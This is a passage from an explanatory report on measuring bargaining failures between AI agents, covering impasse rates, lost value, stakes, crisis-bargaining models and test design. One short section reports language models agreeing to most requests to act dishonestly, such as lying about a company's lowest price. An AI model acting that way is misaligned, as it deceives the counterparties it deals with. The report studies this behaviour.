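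Ali ran 60 such games, each with two versions of the proposer. Ali gave both versions all the payoffs and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, and gave one version a count of how many groups would gain under each plan. The count raised the number of agreements that benefited everyone from 6 to 31 out of 60, an increase of 42 percentage points (95 per cent interval 19 to 59). Across the 120 votes, all 37 offers that helped everyone passed, and the party facing a loss vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it. Those 83 vetoes were all justified, even though each ended a negotiation in which all three groups could have gained.

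In these games, the proposer needs to improve, because more accommodating voters would have accepted plans that left one group worse off. Even the better-informed proposer offered a mutual gain only about as often as one that picked among the four plans at random. A proposer that always put the request to a vote would have offered a mutual gain in all 60 games.

The same paper reports an earlier test with GPT-4.1 that compared unanimity with majority rule, which removes the veto. In 12 games with conflicting interests, each played under two message conditions, 2 of 24 offers passed under unanimity and 15 of 24 under majority rule. The no-deal rate was therefore lower under majority rule, at 38 per cent rather than 92, but all 15 majority deals left one group worse off than under the fallback.

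Ali's main result comes from one model that played all three parts after passing a screening test on choosing the best payoff and voting for it. The payoffs were public, there were only four plans, and nobody could make a counteroffer. The experiment therefore shows that a justified veto and a missed agreement can coincide, but not how often they would in open-ended talks between different models.

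### When agreement depends on the agent's notes

Sometimes a tester can't classify the runs that end without a deal. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents negotiated over a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority would decide whatever they hadn't settled. With the standard prompt, the agents reached agreement in 1 of 180 runs. With the models' built-in reasoning switched on, they reached agreement in none of 135. But when each agent kept a short private notebook of concessions made and received and of open issues, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement.

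To reach agreement, the agents had to write these notes themselves. In further tests, mostly with one Gemini model, they still failed to agree when they had more room to write, thought privately in any form they liked, kept notebooks on other subjects or received a ready-made summary of who had softened their position. Testing the model alone could therefore give almost the opposite result from testing the product.

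Concessions during a negotiation did not predict whether it would end in agreement. In an electricity-shortage scenario, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning softened its position in 93 per cent of runs, but none of the 15 runs produced an agreement. In every run, a core demand was still rejected in the final turns.

The experiment can't show whether these 314 no-deals were inefficient, because the agents had ranked goals and firm limits but no payoffs for the possible agreements or for the authority's ruling. An agent that expected a favourable ruling would have been right to hold out. Part of Andric's answer to this objection is that simple scripted agents reached agreement in up to 14 of 15 runs under the same rules. That proves agreement was possible, but not that it was better than the ruling, because a script that concedes as time runs out does so either way. Giving each agent a score for every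 clause and for the ruling would settle the question. If the agents then held out just as often when the ruling was bad for all of them, the no-deals would be inefficient.

### How much each failure costs

A failure rate treats a lost deal worth 5 the same as one worth 300. Suppose two pairs of agents each have 120 gainful negotiations worth 6,000 in total. One pair fails 24 times over deals worth 5 each and loses 120. The other fails once, over a deal worth 300. The first pair has a failure rate of 20 per cent and loses 2 per cent of the value, while the second has a failure rate below 1 per cent and loses 5 per cent. The companion measure is

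share of value lost = gains available in failed negotiations / gains available in all gainful negotiations.

In the sealed-offer equilibrium, the missed trades would have been worth 0.12 on average, compared with 0.5 for the completed ones. This is why the 44 per cent of gainful trades that fail account for only 16 per cent of the possible gain.

False agreements should be recorded separately, because they destroy value rather than fail to create it. If a supplier with costs of 90 sells to a buyer who values the part at 80, the two lose 10 between them, whatever the price. Where payoffs aren't in money, listing each side's loss is safer than adding the losses up. In Ali's example, the requested plan would have given the three groups 10, 16 and 18 points more than the fallback.

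Negotiations that end in agreement can also lose value. The agents that Liang and Xu tested failed to agree in only 1.1 per cent of negotiations, but they took so long that, counting the delay, they kept just 66 per cent of the possible value, compared with 96 per cent for the theoretical solution. A tester who looked only at impasses would have thought these agents nearly perfect.

Deals with many terms can also fall short by leaving out changes that would have helped both sides. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale and measured how far each contract was from the nearest one that neither side could improve for itself without hurting the other. Telling both agents what the other cared about raised their combined score only from 1.10 to 1.15, where each side scores 1 for its ideal contract. When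 only the seller had this information, the buyer gained and the seller lost.

A tester should report the largest loss as well as the average, because an average can hide the failures that matter most. If 999 failures cost $100 each and one costs $1 million, the average loss is only about $1,100.

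## From laboratory impasse rates to high-stakes conflict

A laboratory test may never produce a failure that costs $1 million. Language models in experiments mostly bargain over tokens, second-hand goods and invented orders. The conflicts people worry about most would involve AI systems that handle a takeover, a patent war or a border dispute for a firm or a government. Anyone who applies a laboratory impasse rate to those cases assumes that the rate would not change with larger stakes, worse fallbacks, firmer commitments, a different pattern of repeated dealings, human supervision or the next software update.

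### Larger stakes

In standard theory, larger stakes don't by themselves change how often negotiators clash. The purchasing agents clash in one encounter out of thirty in their randomised equilibrium whether the saving is $100 or $100 million, because the equilibrium depends only on the ratios between payoffs. Stakes change the rate only if something else the negotiators care about doesn't grow in proportion. For example, someone who would give up $5 for the satisfaction of rejecting an insulting offer probably wouldn't give up $50,000.

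Experiments with people support this, at least when the sums are very large. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) notes that earlier studies had found little change in how people respond to ultimatum offers as the money increased. Its own experiment used much larger sums and a design that led to many low offers. People were less likely to reject the same percentage of a larger sum, and rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose.

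That is evidence that firmness falls, but lower firmness doesn't guarantee fewer impasses. A bargainer who expects the other side to accept almost anything has a reason to ask for more. Suppose higher stakes lower each side's firmness from 0.5 to 0.3 but raise the incompatibility rate from 20 to 60 per cent. The impasse rate then rises slightly, from 5 to 5.4 per cent.

Language models don't respond to stakes in one consistent direction. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against their own copies, in five languages. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the other player received a penalty of 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000,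 which leaves the incentives unchanged.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest | As the numbers grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | Fell, then recovered |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | Rose, then levelled off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | Stayed high |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | Fell slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | Rose sharply |

An average across the five models would hide most of this, because the average varied by only 15 points while Grok's rate varied by 64. Within every model, the effect was also about twice as large in some languages as in others. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the models to maximise a reward, so language itself may not be the cause.

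Nobody loses anything when a model incurs a penalty of 10,000 in a prompt, so the penalty is not a real stake. Han and colleagues found the largest changes in cooperation at the low end of the scale, where many of the penalties became fractions. They found no consistent pattern between the original numbers and the very large ones. The way models process decimals may therefore explain part of the result, although the experiment can't separate that from other explanations. A tester could check by stating the same sum as $0.05 million and as $50,000. If the impasse rate changes, the agent is reacting to the notation.

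Haggling over more expensive goods doesn't isolate the effect of stakes either. In Bergemann and colleagues' price negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 80 per cent of the possible deals as a buyer when its price limit was in the second-lowest fifth, and 90 per cent when it was in the highest. OpenAI's o3 closed 97 to 99 per cent at every level. But buyers with higher limits also had more room to agree with the seller, which the researchers think made up for weaker bargaining.

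A developer also cannot assume that a model will soften at high stakes just because people do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version trained further to give responses people approve of. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, though the further-trained versions did better on one-shot games and opening rounds. Predicting people is different from acting like them, but AI products normally use further-trained models, which seem to predict human behavior less accurately once a negotiation has a history.

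### Worse fallbacks

If the purchasing agents fail to agree, their companies lose a discount. If two states fail to agree, they may fight, and what each gets then depends on its strength and on the cost of fighting. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, restate the standard model of this situation, which James Fearon published in 1995. Suppose two countries dispute a fishing ground worth 1. Country 1 demands a share x, and country 2 accepts or goes to war. Country 1 would win the whole ground with probability p, and war would cost the two countries c1 and c2. Their disagreement payoffs are therefore

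d1 = p − c1 and d2 = 1 − p − c2.

The two countries' expected payoffs from war add up to less than 1, so some peaceful splits leave both better off than war, just as in the demand game. If country 1 knows c2, it demands p + c2, the most country 2 will accept, and there is no war.

The danger comes from not knowing. Suppose country 2's cost is high (cH) with probability q and low (cL) otherwise. Country 1 can safely demand p + cL, or it can demand p + cH and risk war with a low-cost opponent. The risk is worth taking if

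q(p + cH) + (1 − q)(p − c1) > p + cL, or q > (cL + c1)/(cH + c1).

The table shows what happens if p = 0.4 and q = 0.7.

| Costs of war (c1, cL, cH) | Country 1 takes the risk if q exceeds | Its demand | Probability of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 (all doubled) | 0.50 | 1.0 | 30% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 (0.2 added to each) | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0% |

Making war more destructive therefore does not always make it less likely. Doubling all losses from war also doubles the difference in losses between the two kinds of opponent, so country 1 has more to gain by gambling and runs the same risk as before. Adding the same amount to every loss leaves that difference unchanged, and country 1 does not gamble. A tester who makes failure worse for both agents without making them less sure of each other's losses may conclude too quickly that high stakes prevent conflict.

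The risk of conflict also depends on the balance of power. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell 1996) models two sides that take turns making offers, where either can impose a settlement at a cost that only it knows. Weakening one side has opposite effects on the risk of war, because that side accepts more but its opponent demands more. Powell finds that war is least likely when the expected result of fighting is close to the existing division. For example, two equally strong states are at risk of war if one of them holds 80 per cent of the territory. A much stronger state has little reason to fight if it already holds most of the territory. Historical studies that Powell cites disagree on whether equal strength makes peace more likely.

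Experiments that give both agents a fallback of zero can't capture any of this. A tester could start the agents with an existing division, let either one force a settlement at a private cost, and vary how far the forced settlement is from that division.

### Commitments, repeated dealings and human principals

A language model in an experiment can usually concede at any time. A deployed agent may be firmer than it was in the laboratory because other software enforces a limit or because a government has made a public promise. Larger stakes make it easier to back down if the embarrassment of doing so stays the same, but not if a leader would lose office for giving way on a major issue.

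Agents that behave well in repeated games may also behave differently when a relationship is about to end. In Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in round 1 and stayed above 54 per cent through round 9, but never cooperated in round 10, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in the last round. A crisis that could destroy one side resembles round 10 more than round 1, so a long record of routine deals may not reliably predict how agents would behave in one.

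Past clashes can also affect later ones. After an opponent defected, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in the next round only 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent after an opponent cooperated. If bargaining agents retaliate like this, failures will come in runs, and an average impasse rate would not show the chance of a long breakdown.

Human supervisors can rescue a failed negotiation, but they can also block a good deal. Suppose two agents fail to agree 5 per cent of the time. If their supervisors rescue 60 per cent of those failures but reject 4 per cent of the agreed deals, the overall failure rate rises to 5.8 per cent. Supervisors also need time, which a deadline may not allow.

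Principals may also make an agent more deceptive. Affonso cites work by Köbis and others in which language models complied with 79 to 98 per cent of requests to act dishonestly, while human agents complied with 42 per cent. An AI agent might agree to lie about a company's lowest price when an employee would refuse.

An instruction to cooperate can backfire. Han and colleagues told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. At every payoff scale, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, and at the two smallest scales all five models did. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, so some models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason. A government that tells its agent to be cooperative should check whether the agent then cooperates.

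### How long a measured rate lasts

A new version of a model can behave very differently from the old one. Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 with GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 with Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 with Gemini 3.

A company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects slightly less than twice as often, with the rate rising from about 50 to 94 per cent. Affonso overstates the change by warning that the new model would defect 33 times more often. Cooperation falls by a factor of 33 between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, which cooperates even less than GPT-5 Mini.

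Not every release brings such a shift. Four larger Anthropic models from two generations each cooperated 69 to 71.5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, close to GPT-4o Mini's rate, although it played only fixed strategies. These figures measure cooperation, so they don't show how much the impasse rate changed.

An impasse rate is measured for a pair of agents, so it can go out of date when either one changes. Suppose each developer has a 30 per cent chance of making a relevant change in any quarter. The measured rate then has a 49 per cent chance of staying current for one quarter and about a 6 per cent chance of staying current for a year. A company can keep its own agent on an old version but can't stop the other side from updating.

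After an update, a tester can easily check whether an agent's demands have changed by collecting solo demands again. With 100 demands from before the update and 100 from after it, the tester can detect a shift of about 14 percentage points or more in how often the agent makes a particular demand. If the demands have shifted, the tester should repeat the live matches. Firmness needs a separate check, because an agent can keep making the same demands while becoming less willing to give them up.

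### Records of real bargaining

People who bargain on eBay fail to agree much more often than the language models in recent haggling tests. Each side on eBay has 48 hours to reply and can make up to three offers, according to NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 88 million listings that allowed offers, over 25 million of which led to bargaining. It reports that a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, while most ended in disagreement or a delayed agreement.

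The drop that Backus and colleagues measured in the German messaging experiment implies, as a rough estimate, that about 57 per cent of the negotiations with messages would have failed without them.

By comparison, o3 missed only 2 per cent of the deals it could have made as a buyer. But this doesn't show that software bargains better than people, because the eBay figure includes negotiations in which no deal would have benefited both sides. It also counts two failures when a buyer makes offers on three identical cameras and buys one, though the buyer loses nothing.

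Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimate upper and lower limits for the share of failed eBay negotiations that were inefficient. Their least restrictive assumption is that people accept and reject offers sensibly. They can narrow the limits by also assuming, for example, that buyers who value an item more don't make lower offers. Even with millions of records, estimates of the inefficient impasse rate depend on assumptions about what each side would have accepted.

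AI agents are starting to act in real markets too. Affonso mentions that Perplexity's shopping assistant completes purchases and that marketplaces with AI agents on both sides are emerging. Agents can make incompatible demands when they negotiate, but not when they buy at a posted price. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 project in which Kong and others tested a bargaining agent, FishBargain, with real sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu.

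An operator's own records would include its agent's limit but usually not the other side's. Two companies could solve this by each giving its agent's limit to an independent auditor after each negotiation, along with the final offers and model versions. The auditor could then tell them how many of their failures were inefficient without revealing either company's limits to the other.

### When a test finds no failures

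The most dangerous failures may be too rare to appear in a test at all. Suppose two agents complete 480 negotiations, the number Liang and Xu ran for each pairing of top models, and none fails. If the true failure rate is r and the negotiations are independent, the chance of such a perfect record is

(1 − r)^480.

The chance of seeing no failures in 480 trials is 5 per cent when the true failure rate is about 0.62 per cent, so any rate up to that level is consistent with the result at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure would have raised the limit to about 1 per cent.

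At a rate of 0.62 per cent, agents that negotiate 10,000 times a year would fail about 62 times, and the chance of at least one failure would pass 50 per cent after about 110 negotiations. A company can tolerate that for routine orders, but not if each failure means a war or a bankruptcy. A tester would need about 30,000 negotiations without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, and 3 million to show that it is below one in a million.

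The limit is much higher if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 480 negotiations are 12 scenarios repeated 40 times each, and the agents either always or never fail in a given scenario. The tester then has only 12 independent observations, and up to 22 per cent of all scenarios could still lead to failure.

Even independent trials are little help if they rarely include the relevant situation. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is a crisis in which the agents fail half the time, and they never fail otherwise. A random sample of 480 encounters has a 62 per cent chance of including no crisis and a 79 per cent chance of showing no failure. If the tester instead runs ten simulated crises, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 99.9 per cent. Looking for dangerous situations can therefore be more useful than adding routine trials, provided the agents act in a simulated crisis as they would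 in a real one.

### Does the same structure mean the same risk?

The argument for applying laboratory findings to high-stakes conflict is that both can be modeled with the same structure. Powell presents one game as a model of both lawsuits and disputes over territory. In each, an agreement could leave both sides better off than fighting, but neither knows how much the other would lose in a fight. An agent that overestimates the other side's losses will ask for too much when negotiating either a discount or a border.

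Fey and colleagues show that the lack of an outside authority to enforce agreements between states, one objection here, may matter less than it seems. They let country 1 reopen the deal after country 2 accepts its risky demand. Acceptance reveals that country 2 has the high cost of war, but country 1 has already demanded the most that such an opponent would accept, so it has no reason to ask for more. The risk of war stays the same.

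Other differences are harder to dismiss. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger may prefer to fight now because it doubts that the rival, once stronger, will keep to a peaceful deal. A test in which both agents' strength stays constant can't produce this kind of failure.

States in a crisis also differ from buyers in what they hide. A buyer usually hides how much the item is worth to them, and a buyer who values it highly loses more by holding out for a lower price. A state hides its cost of fighting, but any given peaceful split is worth the same to a weak state as to a strong one. A weak state can therefore imitate a strong one by rejecting the first offer and waiting for a better one. Haggling tests that reward patience may be poor evidence of how an AI system would handle such a bluff.

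Because of these differences, laboratory impasse rates can't safely be applied to high-stakes conflict, but some effects should still run in the same direction. This is most likely for rival fairness norms, because they increased failures both among people dividing lottery tickets and among reinforcement-learning agents. More room for agreement should also reduce failures, since both sides can misjudge each other and still reach a deal. Messages should reduce clashes when the two sides mainly need to coordinate, but less reliably when one side makes claims that the other can't check. Hard limits on both sides should make any clash more likely to end in impasse, although they may also lead each side to demand less in the first place.

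The effects of two other factors in laboratory experiments were too inconsistent to extrapolate to high-stakes conflict. Stating larger payoffs made some models more cooperative and others less so. Using the same model on both sides was associated with more clashes in one experiment and higher earnings in another.
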